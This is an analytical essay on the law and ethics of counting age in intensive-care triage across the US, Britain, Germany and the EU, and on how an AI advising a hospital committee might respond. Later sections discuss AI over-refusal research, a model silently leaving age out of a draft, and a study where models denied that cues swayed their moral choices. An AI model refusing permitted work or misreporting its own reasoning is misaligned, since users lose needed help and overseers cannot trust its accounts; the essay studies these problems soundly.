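Section 92.210 of the rules HHS issued in 2024 comes closer to addressing language models than the American provisions above, none of which was written with them in mind. HHS issued the rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. Section 92.210 covers "patient care decision support tools", which can include a printed flowchart, a scoring system like APACHE II or an AI model if a hospital uses it to support clinical decisions.

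A hospital may not discriminate through such a tool on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025 it has also had continuing duties to make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A hospital adopting APACHE II would easily see that age is one of the inputs. The hospital doesn't have to remove age from every tool, because Section 1557 builds on the 1975 Act and a hospital can still use age where that Act allows it.

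These duties are harder to apply to a language model. A hospital can see that APACHE II adds 6 points at age 75. But if it gives a model a patient's full record and asks for a recommendation, it may not know how much the patient's age affected the answer. To test this, it could run the same case several times, changing only the age. Section 92.210 may not apply when a committee asks a model to draft a policy, because drafting a policy is a step removed from treating a patient. The committee's flowchart would clearly be covered once doctors used it.

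In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi vacated the parts of the 2024 rules that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The judgment did not affect section 92.210. But HHS has rewritten its Section 1557 rules twice since first issuing them in 2016, so a hospital can't safely assume that the present wording will last.

### Britain's exception for age

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, covers hospitals as providers of services. It defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. If a hospital refuses a bed to patients because of their race or sex, it can't defend itself by showing that it had a good reason. But section 13(2) allows a hospital to treat an adult less favourably because of age if it can show that doing so is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

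The Act also covers indirect discrimination, which happens when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Ranking patients by remaining life expectancy is an example, because it disadvantages older people without mentioning their age. A hospital can justify such a rule in the same way whichever characteristic is involved. The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination therefore matters a great deal for race but less for age, where the hospital has to answer much the same question in either case.

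Suppose an English hospital adopts White and Lo's tiebreaker and B loses the bed to A. The hospital might say it aimed to give more people the chance of a full life, or to save as many years of life as possible. A court could well accept either aim as legitimate. The hospital would then have to show that the tiebreaker was suited to the aim and went no further than was reasonably necessary. A rule that applies only between patients with the same chance of survival is more likely to pass this test than a rule that keeps everyone over 75 out of intensive care. If the aim was to save the patients most likely to survive, the hospital would also have to explain why it used age rather than frailty.

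The burden of proof is on the hospital, so it helps to have written reasons. As public bodies, NHS hospitals must also have due regard to equality when they make policy. The review by Lignou and colleagues suggests that British decision-makers have seldom discussed the ethics of age openly. If so, some of them would struggle to explain their rules to a judge.

Disability has more protection. A hospital that gave C lower priority for being disabled would be discriminating directly and could not justify it. The hospital might say instead that it was responding to C's limited mobility, as measured by a questionnaire. The Act deals separately with unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from a disability, and a hospital can justify that if it is proportionate. C's lawyers would argue that the quality weight is just a way of counting the disability. They would have a strong case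 when two patients compete for one bed, and a weaker one when NICE uses the same weights to compare medicines for large groups.

In Britain, NICE advised hospitals on 20 March 2020 to assess the frailty of adults admitted during the pandemic when deciding whether to give them critical care. The scale it recommended gives worse scores to people who need help with daily tasks, including many healthy young people with disabilities. Disability groups threatened legal action, and within a week NICE had told hospitals not to use the scale for younger people or for those with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism. It kept the scale for older patients.

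### Germany's rule and its disappearance

For almost three years, Germany had a statute that addressed the committee's exact problem. The statute grew out of a complaint by people with severe disabilities, who feared that hospitals would pass them over if intensive-care beds ran out during the pandemic. Doctors then had only the recommendations of their professional societies to guide them. In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the legislature had to protect disabled people in such a shortage, since the constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability.

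Germany's parliament responded in December 2022 by adding section 5c to the Protection Against Infection Act. As the Library of Congress explains in *Germany*, doctors could allocate scarce intensive care only according to patients' current and short-term probability of survival. They could not use disability, age or frailty as criteria. Two doctors with at least two years' experience of intensive care normally had to examine the patients independently and agree on the decision. Doctors could not take a bed from one patient to give it to another.

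Under section 5c, A, B and C would have tied. Neither C's quality weight nor the years B had lived or had left would have counted. If B had already been in the bed when A arrived, B would have kept it, even if A had a much better chance of survival. But the section applied only when a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage, so doctors would not have had to follow it in a shortage caused only by a train crash.

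Fourteen doctors challenged the section with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. They argued that it interfered with their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their occupation. In September 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected the argument about conscience, because the doctors had not pointed to specific treatment decisions, but it accepted the one about occupation. Choosing a treatment is part of a doctor's occupation, so the legislature could restrict that choice only through a law that met every constitutional requirement. Section 5c didn't, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The federal parliament may pass laws to control infectious disease, but the court considered triage a way of coping with the consequences of a pandemic, and left it to Germany's 16 states.

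Two of the eight judges dissented. The majority did not need to decide whether the criteria themselves were constitutional, so the judgment is not authority for or against letting doctors count age. According to the Library of Congress, the decision is retroactive, so legally section 5c never took effect. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, concludes that the section no longer binds doctors and considers how this affects their risk of prosecution.

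The 2021 ruling still stands, so some legislature has to pass a law protecting disabled patients. It is less certain that any legislature has to do the same for older patients, because the clause behind the ruling covers disability and the German constitution's list of forbidden grounds doesn't include age. The Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Menschenwürde garantieren* (2026), a motion by the opposition Christian Democrats in Bremen's state parliament, describes the ruling as if it had required protection for age too. The motion asks for a state law that forbids disadvantaging patients on either ground. Bremen may choose to pass such a law if it has the power, whether or not the constitution requires it.

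*Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (Wahlen, 2025), a parliamentary question from a Green member in Berlin, asked the city's government what it would do after the triage rules in Germany's Infection Protection Act were declared unconstitutional. The government replied that the states now had the power to legislate and that all 16 should have the same rules. Without common rules, a patient's chances could depend on which state they were in. The government added that the states would have to consider the interests of both disabled and older people.

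The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, wants the states to restore most of section 5c and add to it. In its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, published in April 2026, the alliance asks them to exclude age, remaining life expectancy and any judgement about quality of life. Doctors could consider frailty or another illness only where it directly affected the patient's chance of surviving intensive care. Each hospital would appoint someone to represent disabled patients, and doctors would record the facts behind every decision.

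The council doesn't want doctors to compare the chances of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving, which goes beyond the usual case for equal claims. In the earlier example of ten beds and twenty patients, all twenty would then have the same claim, and a lottery among them would save two fewer people on average than choosing the patients most likely to survive. The council argues that comparing chances invites prejudice about disability. That is a serious concern, but two lives for every ten beds is a lot to lose to avoid it, and the independent examinations that the council also supports might reduce the prejudice with fewer deaths.

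In June 2026 the state health ministers, meeting as the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz (2026), agreed with no votes against that Germany needs a law to protect disabled people from discrimination when life-saving resources are scarce and to give doctors legal certainty. They commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass such a law or it has to be federal after all, and on what it must contain at a minimum. Their resolution doesn't mention age. A law that did only what the ministers agreed on could therefore protect C and leave doctors free to rank B last.

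### The European Union's rules for triage software

EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment, but no equivalent directive covers health care. The European Commission proposed one in 2008, but the member states could not agree on it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does prohibit age discrimination, but it binds national authorities only when they implement EU law. National law therefore mostly determines whether a hospital may consider age.

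The EU regulates the software instead. The AI Act of 2024 classes the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use of AI. Suppliers of triage systems must assess and reduce risks to health and fundamental rights, check their data for bias, keep records, and ensure that people can oversee and override the system. Public hospitals that use one must also assess its likely effect on patients' fundamental rights. The Act does not list permitted criteria, so a triage system that gives priority to the young could comply with it, as long as national law allowed that priority.

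The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A hospital could therefore use an older triage system for years before the Act required its supplier to check it for bias.

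The same regulation makes such checks easier by letting more organisations process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. The law treats health data as sensitive, but not age. The hospital therefore needs little more than dates of birth to test whether a system is unfair to B, but to test whether it is unfair to C, it needs medical information that it has to handle much more carefully.

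The AI Act applies to systems whose output is used in the EU, even if the developer is abroad. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, includes this provision. It is less clear whether the Act's rules on triage apply to a general-purpose language model, because the high-risk list depends on a system's intended use, and the developer may never have intended the model for triage. A hospital that sets up such a model to rank emergency patients can take on the supplier's duties, because it has given the model a new purpose. A committee that only asks the model to compare arguments about age probably hasn't given it a new purpose.

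### Who has to comply

Nearly all of these rules apply to whoever provides or pays for care. The American ones bind hospitals, insurers and agencies that receive federal money, or the federal government itself. The Equality Act binds service providers and public authorities. Persad and colleagues broke no discrimination law by publishing the complete lives system, because publishing it did not deny treatment to anyone. The same would be true of a committee member who argued for fair innings but lost the vote. A hospital that ranked patients by the complete lives system would have to defend the age priority under the 1975 Act or section 13(2).

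There are exceptions. The Affordable Care Act forbids the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute from even developing a QALY threshold, so the restriction applies well before any patient is refused treatment. In Britain, someone who knowingly helps a hospital to discriminate unlawfully can share responsibility for it. The German court acted in 2021 partly because doctors might follow professional recommendations that put disabled people at risk, even though the societies that wrote them hadn't allocated any beds. The court required a law for the people making the decisions.

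An advisory model is in a similar position to those societies when a committee asks it for a draft. It can explain fair innings, work out what the view implies for A, B and C, and write a tiebreaker, without any of them losing a bed. If the committee adopts the tiebreaker, the hospital is responsible for it under the Equality Act or section 92.210, even though a model suggested it. But if the hospital connects the model to its admissions system and staff routinely accept its rankings, the model's output is in practice the hospital's decision, although legally the hospital is still the one that made it.

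Whether the developer would share the liability is unsettled. A model isn't a legal person, so a patient would have to sue a company. Section 92.210 regulates hospitals' use of tools and doesn't cover a developer that receives no federal health funding. The British rule on knowingly helping fits poorly when a company doesn't know what a particular committee has asked its model. Developers of tools for a specific purpose may face more legal risk. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software, a federal court in California decided in 2024 that job applicants could pursue a discrimination claim against the software's supplier as an agent of the employers who used it. In 2025 it let a claim on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over go forward as a group action. But employment law expressly covers employers' agents, while the 1975 Act has no matching provision for hospitals.

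Negligence and product liability claims are difficult for a different reason: the claimant must prove that the advice caused the harm. Suppose a hospital follows a model's unlawful recommendation and puts B last, when a lawful rule would have been a lottery among the three patients. B has lost a one-in-three chance of getting the bed, and might have died even with it. English courts usually require a patient to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a man whose chance of being cured of cancer had fallen from 42 to 25 per cent after a doctor's mistake. B's family would face the same obstacle in a negligence claim. A discrimination claim against the hospital would suit them better, since they would need to show only that it had treated B less favourably because of age and could not justify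 doing so.

A new EU directive on defective products, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product. If a defect in a triage system causes a patient's death, the family can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. A general-purpose model is much less obviously defective because it drafted an age tiebreaker for a committee that asked for one, particularly in a country where such a tiebreaker might be lawful. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault.

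## The case for an AI that declines to use age

The committee's model could draft an age tiebreaker without breaking discrimination law, because compliance is the hospital's responsibility. The model's developer might still want it to decline, either by refusing the request or by leaving age out of its answer.

One reason for an AI to decline to use age is that its mistakes could spread to many hospitals. If a committee adopts a bad rule on a model's advice, patients may die who would have lived under a better one. Human committees make bad rules too, but they don't all make the same one. Suppose 200 hospitals write their own rules and 20 of them misjudge age. Doctors can compare the results at those 20 with the results at the other 180. If all 200 start from a draft by the same model, they may all repeat its mistake, and doctors would have no hospital with a different enough rule to reveal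 it.

The request also doesn't show which law applies, since committees in Birmingham, Boston and Bremen could all type the same sentence. The tiebreaker might be lawful in Birmingham but not in Boston, and a model trained before September 2025 might still describe Germany's section 5c as valid law. Asking where the hospital is would settle which country's law applies, but not whether that law has changed since the model was trained.

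An AI also can't be held accountable the way a doctor can. A doctor who recommends putting B last could lose their licence and may have to face B's family. The hospital remains legally responsible when an AI makes the recommendation, but its staff may feel less responsible if they can say the computer suggested the rule.

B might also object to a machine doing the ranking. Someone can accept losing a bed after people have thought hard about the choice, and still find it degrading for software to mark them down for being 75. This objection is strongest when the software makes the decision, and weaker when a committee asks it for arguments and then decides for itself.

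### Refusing the request and leaving age out

If the model refuses the whole request, the committee might get this reply:

> I can't help write a rule for choosing which patients receive intensive care. Your clinicians, ethics committee and legal advisers should make that decision.

If the model answers with age left out, the reply might be:

> A doctor should rank patients by their chance of surviving the present illness with treatment, drawing lots between those with the same chance. A second doctor should check each ranking, and staff should record the clinical reasons for it.

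The refusal is less useful, but committee members know they have received nothing and will look elsewhere. The second reply gives them a workable rule, and they may not realise that the model has settled a moral dispute for them. The draft adopts the equal-claims view without telling the committee that Williams or Persad and colleagues would have put B last.

Leaving age out isn't automatically the cautious choice, either. If A and B were the only candidates, a lottery would save 25 years of life on average, whereas always choosing A would save 40. Someone who thinks those 15 years matter will see the draft as a mistake as serious as any other. A developer who prefers to leave age out therefore has to defend the view that the candidates have equal claims, or at least explain why a model should leave age out by default when people disagree.

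The AI could fix the lack of openness by adding one sentence: "I have left patients' ages out of this draft." This isn't a full warning, because it leaves out why age is contested and what the law allows, but it lets the committee ask for a different draft.

### Germany's rule for self-driving cars

The best-known official precedent for keeping age out of a machine's decisions is a German rule for automated driving. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of philosophers, lawyers, engineers, theologians and others, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. In unavoidable accidents, the ninth prohibits any distinction by personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution.

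Part of the commission's reasoning is about who decides, and when. A driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully under German law, but a court can look back at the emergency and find the driver not culpable. A programmer writes the instruction for such an emergency months earlier, for every car and for situations nobody has seen yet. The commission doubted that anyone could turn a court's judgement of a particular case into a general rule. It also worried that if the state or a manufacturer fixed the correct answer in advance, people would lose the freedom to make the most serious moral choices for themselves.

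The other part is about human dignity. In the Technical University of Munich's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge explained that nobody may program a car to hit "the man with the walking frame" when in doubt. The commission was more willing to let cars be programmed to reduce the number of people hurt. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who those few will be. An instruction to spare the young doesn't lower everyone's risk on any given day, since it makes the roads safer for a child but more dangerous for a pensioner.

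German law has since adopted the ban on distinctions. According to the law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, autonomous vehicles may not put one life before another because of personal characteristics, although the law does not explicitly forbid comparing numbers of lives.

The rule is a weaker precedent for advice than it first appears. A car that swerves may kill a pedestrian who was in no danger, whereas A, B and C are all dying already and the hospital can rescue only one. The commission acknowledged that a different decision may be necessary when several lives are already under immediate threat, and its members could not agree about such cases. They were discussing how many people to save, not whom, so they didn't endorse counting age, but they also did not settle the kind of case for which the committee needs a rule.

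The commission's worry about freedom also applies differently to advice, because a model that explains fair innings leaves the decision with the committee and gives its members more to consider, whereas a car's program takes the decision away from the driver. The precedent fits much better if staff routinely accept a model's rankings, because the model's developer is then in much the same position as the car's programmer.

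### What a liver score did to younger patients

Critics of an AI that declines to use age argue that age can still affect decisions when nobody mentions it. Britain's system for allocating donor livers is an example. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has offered many livers to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. The score is the difference between how long the patient is predicted to survive with that liver and without it, based on 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the patient.

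The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that the NHS considered three aims: treating the sickest first, getting the most life from each liver, and giving it to whoever would gain the most. It chose the third, which combines the other two. None of the three includes age. The score the NHS uses counts only five years of survival, because it lacked good data for longer periods. This limits the advantage that the third aim seems to give the young, who have more years to gain.

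Suppose a 65-year-old patient would live one year without a transplant and 15 with it, and a 30-year-old would live three years without it and 40 with it.

| Patient's age | Years gained over a lifetime | Years gained within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 | 37 | 2 |

The five-year limit reverses the order because it cuts off most of the younger patient's gain, while their better chance of surviving the wait still counts against them.

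Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group pointed this out in 2015, three years before the scheme began. They think the NHS may not have realised how large the effect would be. Public explanations of the score focused on its inputs, but a score's effect on different groups often depends more on what it predicts.

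The first prominent criticism in a medical journal concerned cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added a tumour to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This lowered the patients' chance of being offered a liver, because the score predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant. Adding a small tumour roughly doubled their predicted survival.

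In 2024, Attia and other researchers tested the effect of age by combining synthetic data with the records of patients at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. Of these patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The older and younger patients were equally ill on UKELD, a measure of severity based on blood tests, but their scores differed widely.

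| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The scores are medians, so they don't exactly match the differences between the rows above. Nearly all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while still too well to meet the usual minimum for a transplant, but many younger patients had to become critically ill to score that high. The scores are modelled from one unit's patients, so we can't tell from them how many younger people died as a result.

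The scheme also has defenders. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement may have come from replacing regional lists with a national one. The longer record is less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent since 2018, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before.

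The NHS updated the score's estimates in October 2022 and removed the effect of whether the patient was in hospital in May 2023. Neither change lifted the five-year limit. In April 2025 seven patient organisations asked for a review of how the score weighs age and for more emphasis on years gained after the fifth (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. According to *NLOS*, the charity's response that September, the official review then recommended that a revised scheme should not use age as an "unadjusted variable". It also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, would help lead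 its implementation.

The case is imperfect evidence against omitting age, because age was always one of the score's inputs. Dropping it would probably narrow the gap, since younger and older patients with the same blood results would get more similar scores. Defenders of omission can fairly cite the review's recommendation on age. But without age the score would still leave out everything after year five, so the patient of 30 would get no credit for the decades that most people would think relevant.

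The committee's draft has the same problem, because a rule based on near-term survival also needs a cut-off. A and B tie if the cut-off is one year or five years, but A gets priority if it is 20 years.

On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children will get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Under the old rules, children came behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and doctors and families had complained that children were waiting five times as long as adults. They could complain because people could see the rule and compare waiting times by age. A hospital checking its own triage rule has to make the same comparison, and a model that won't discuss age can't help with it.

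### Who goes without an answer

Most people who ask a model about age and triage aren't choosing between patients. A philosophy student might want to know why Harris changed his mind about fair innings. B's daughter might want to know whether a hospital in Leeds can lawfully refuse her father a bed because he is 75, and what to ask for if it does. If the model refuses to answer, the student can go to a library, but the daughter may have only a few hours and may have to rely on what the hospital tells her.

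Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whose story the *Financial Times* reported in 2023, had this kind of difficulty with the liver score. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she found out about the score by accident, that her doctors knew little about it, and that NHS staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand an explanation. She learned how it treated younger patients from a web app built by a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, and his team. An advisory model that declined to discuss age would not have helped her understand this.

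Research on excessive refusal gives some reason to expect such failures. Developers teach models to refuse through training examples, and a model can generalise from these to harmless requests that look similar. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger set of prompts and found that models that refused harmful requests more often generally refused harmless ones more often too.

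Companies have since replaced most of the models in those studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, and neither group designed its test around triage. But researchers now treat over-refusal as a standard safety problem. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, for example, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained a model on economic games and checked it for over-refusal as well as bias and false statements. A question about putting a 75-year-old last for treatment looks a lot like a request to discriminate, so a developer who wants refusals in this area should test whether students and relatives still get answers.

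### A narrower refusal

People who think an AI should decline to use age can accept most of these drawbacks as reasons for it to decline less often. Under a narrower rule, the model would decline to use age only in live decisions about particular patients. It would still explain fair innings to the student, tell B's daughter about the Equality Act and draft an age tiebreaker for the committee. But if a doctor pasted in two patients' records and asked who should get the bed, the model would not choose between them by age.

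The reasons for declining are strongest in that situation, because the doctor may act within minutes, with no committee to catch a mistake, and a real person will die. Lütge makes a related distinction between general programming, whose victims nobody can identify beforehand, and a decision to bring about the death of a particular individual. The doctor also loses little from the refusal if the hospital already has a rule. A doctor can see without a language model that 30 and 75 fall into different life stages, and the model could still find the hospital's policy or summarise each patient's clinical condition.

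A live decision is harder to recognise. The committee's three patients are invented, but a request about them could look the same as one about real patients whose doctor has removed their names. If the model treats every detailed case as real, it will refuse to work through the examples that committees and students need, but if it accepts the user's word that a case is hypothetical, a doctor in a hurry can get round the refusal by calling a real case hypothetical. A hospital that sets up the model can help by telling it whether it is being used in the admissions system or in the policy office.

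The narrow version also does little to prevent a mistake from spreading to many hospitals. A bad tiebreaker may affect hundreds of patients before anyone revises it, while a bad answer about one bed affects the two or three who need it. Defenders can reply that a committee has weeks to take legal advice and consult patients, while a doctor deciding at three in the morning does not. That is a good reason to treat the two requests differently if the committee uses the time and knows which parts of the draft to question.

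## The case for an AI that answers with a warning

A committee can question an age tiebreaker only if it notices the tiebreaker in its draft and knows why people object to it. A model that answers with a warning would write the tiebreaker, point it out, and explain the objections. The committee would get the help it asked for and learn that the tiebreaker is a choice about values, which medical evidence alone can't settle. That choice would stay with the people who may have to defend it to B's family or to a judge.

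Flagging may also reduce the risk that 200 hospitals copy one model's mistake, since committees that can see the alternatives are less likely to all choose the same one. It also helps B's daughter, who learns that an English hospital needs a good justification for counting her father's age, and whom she can ask for it.

### What a useful flag contains

A useful flag identifies the criterion, who defends it and who rejects it. It gives the criterion's legal status where the user is, with the date of that information. It also shows how the ranking changes without the criterion, and names who has the authority to decide. For a committee at an English hospital, it might read:

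> This draft uses age as a tiebreaker. If patients have the same chance of survival, it gives priority to those who have lived through fewer stages of life. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel defend priority for younger patients. The philosopher John Harris came to reject it, and so did Spain's health ministry during the pandemic. Section 13(2) of the Equality Act 2010 allows the rule only if the hospital can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim (my information dates from March 2026). With the tiebreaker, A and C each have a one-in-two chance of getting the bed and B has none. Without it, all three patients have a one-in-three chance. Your trust's board should decide whether to adopt it, after taking legal advice.

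The names and the section number matter because the committee can look them up. A flag that said only "Some ethicists disagree" would appeal to authority without giving the committee anything to check. Models often do this. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer from a chatbot. About 32 per cent of the answers appeared to invoke research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a web address.

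The committee may also want to compare the tiebreaker with other criteria. The table assumes that the hospital draws lots whenever patients tie.

| Criterion | Ranking | A's chance of the bed | B's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair innings, threshold of 70 | A and C tie, then B | 1 in 2 | None | 1 in 2 |
| QALYs | A, then C, then B | Certain | None | None |
| Equal-value life-years | A and C tie, then B | 1 in 2 | None | 1 in 2 |
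| Near-term survival | All three tie | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

C's chance ranges from none to one in two, and B has a chance only under near-term survival. Fair innings and equal-value life-years give the same ranking here, but for different reasons. If A had another illness that left only one year to live, fair innings would still rank A level with C and ahead of B, but equal-value life-years would rank C first, B second and A last. A committee that saw only the original ranking might adopt one rule thinking it was the other.

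The standard line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." would not be enough here, because the committee could check every fact in its draft, find no mistake, and still not realise that serious people think the rule is unjust.

### How often models give warnings

Models used to attach a similar line to many of their medical answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional. These appeared in 26.3 per cent of answers from the one 2022 model they tested and 0.97 per cent of answers from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

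Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor, which is far more common. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patients' queries to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97 per cent told the user to consult a medical professional, and the advice was more pressing when the case was more urgent. Grok 3, which was in both studies, never gave the disclaimer that Sharma and colleagues were looking for, but it almost always told people to see a doctor.

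Newer models have surpassed all of these, and neither team asked about allocating beds. Still, advice on whom to consult is closer to what a flag should contain than a general statement of the model's limits, and of the two, it was the one the models still gave.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among models that interpret medical images, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers. That makes some sense if the only purpose of a warning is to catch mistakes. But accuracy would be a bad reason to drop a warning about age, because even a model that never got a fact wrong would have no authority to decide whether being 75 should count against B.

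### Whether people heed them

The most obvious objection to flagging is that people ignore warnings, and much of the evidence on stock warnings supports it. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time when the advice came with a prominent warning and 15.3 per cent when it didn't. But so few students followed the advice in either group that a warning couldn't have lowered the rate much. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who trust AI more.

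A reminder to verify a model's advice helped in part of an experiment with about 400 online workers (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*). The workers answered logic questions, read advice from a model that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answers. When the advice was bad, they kept their own answer 56 per cent of the time if it ended with the reminder, and 44 per cent of the time if it did not. They followed good advice at least as often with the reminder as without it. When workers estimated the number of objects in a picture, the reminder did not reliably help them tell good advice from bad. Each worker answered only two questions of each kind, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed reminder they see all the time.

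*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Describing where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, as did citing sources, which makes an answer easier to check. Explanations without sources made people rely more on an answer whether it was right or wrong. This is another reason for a flag to cite section 13(2) instead of only describing the law.

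Even a specific warning isn't always enough. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which 669 people edited AI-written paragraphs about their political views. Some first had to acknowledge a pop-up warning that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme. Those who saw the warning edited the paragraphs no more than the others did, and were just as likely to prefer them to their own.

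Defenders of flagging can answer that those writers learned of a general tendency and had to find its effects themselves, whereas the committee would learn which sentence of its draft puts B last and what happens if it deletes that sentence. This should make the flag harder to ignore, but that is an inference, because the experiments tested warnings about errors and distortion, not about contested values.

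There is also some evidence from ordinary use. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, the ratio of users who asked for evidence to users who carried on was 1.47 times as high when the answer contained a disclaimer. The ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was 1.67 times as high. The disclaimers may not have caused these differences, because models may add them to less reliable answers that people would have questioned anyway.

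The action a warning recommends may also matter. Reis and colleagues cite Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, as finding that people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. But they also cite Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025), *Always Check Important Information!*, as evidence that disclaimers alone may change very little.

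A model can at least avoid tiring people with warnings by saving the full warning for answers where the contested criterion changes who gets the bed. If B also had by far the worst chance of survival, B would come last under every criterion in the table, and a short note that the draft uses age would be enough. A philosophy student who asks why Harris changed his mind doesn't need a warning about the Equality Act.

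### When the flag itself is wrong

Legal information goes out of date, as it did with Germany's triage rule, and a wrong statement about the law could do more harm than none. The warning therefore needs a date and a section number, so that the hospital's lawyer could find out in a few minutes whether the law has changed. A model that can search the web should check the law before answering, and say so if it can't.

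A warning doesn't help if nobody reads it. A hospital that offers patients its own chatbot also shouldn't expect a warning to protect it from liability. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

A model can also be wrong about how it reached its answer. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave two models moral choices, including triage cases, with cues meant to sway them. They then asked each model whether there had been any attempt to influence it. Sometimes a cue backfired and pushed the model's choices the other way. In 78 per cent of the statistically significant backfires, the model identified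 the cue but denied that it had made any difference.

A model that ranks patients might therefore report that it ignored age when it hadn't. This is less of a problem for the committee's draft, because its criteria are written down and anyone can apply them to A, B and C. Rerunning the case with different ages tests a ranking better than asking the model which factors it used.

### Equal space and unequal support

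A flag that gives one sentence to a criterion's defenders and one to its critics can make the two sides look equally numerous, which is sometimes badly misleading. For example, few pandemic guidelines included fair innings, but a committee might not guess this from a flag that names two supporters and two opponents.

The model's warning can describe how much support a criterion has, and among whom. Players of the Moral Machine game favoured the young, for example, while Londoners who discussed triage at length rejected the "fair innings" argument for doing so. Saying only that the public is divided would hide the difference between a quick choice in a game and hours of discussion. These details make the warning longer, so the model might give them only for the criterion the committee is about to adopt.

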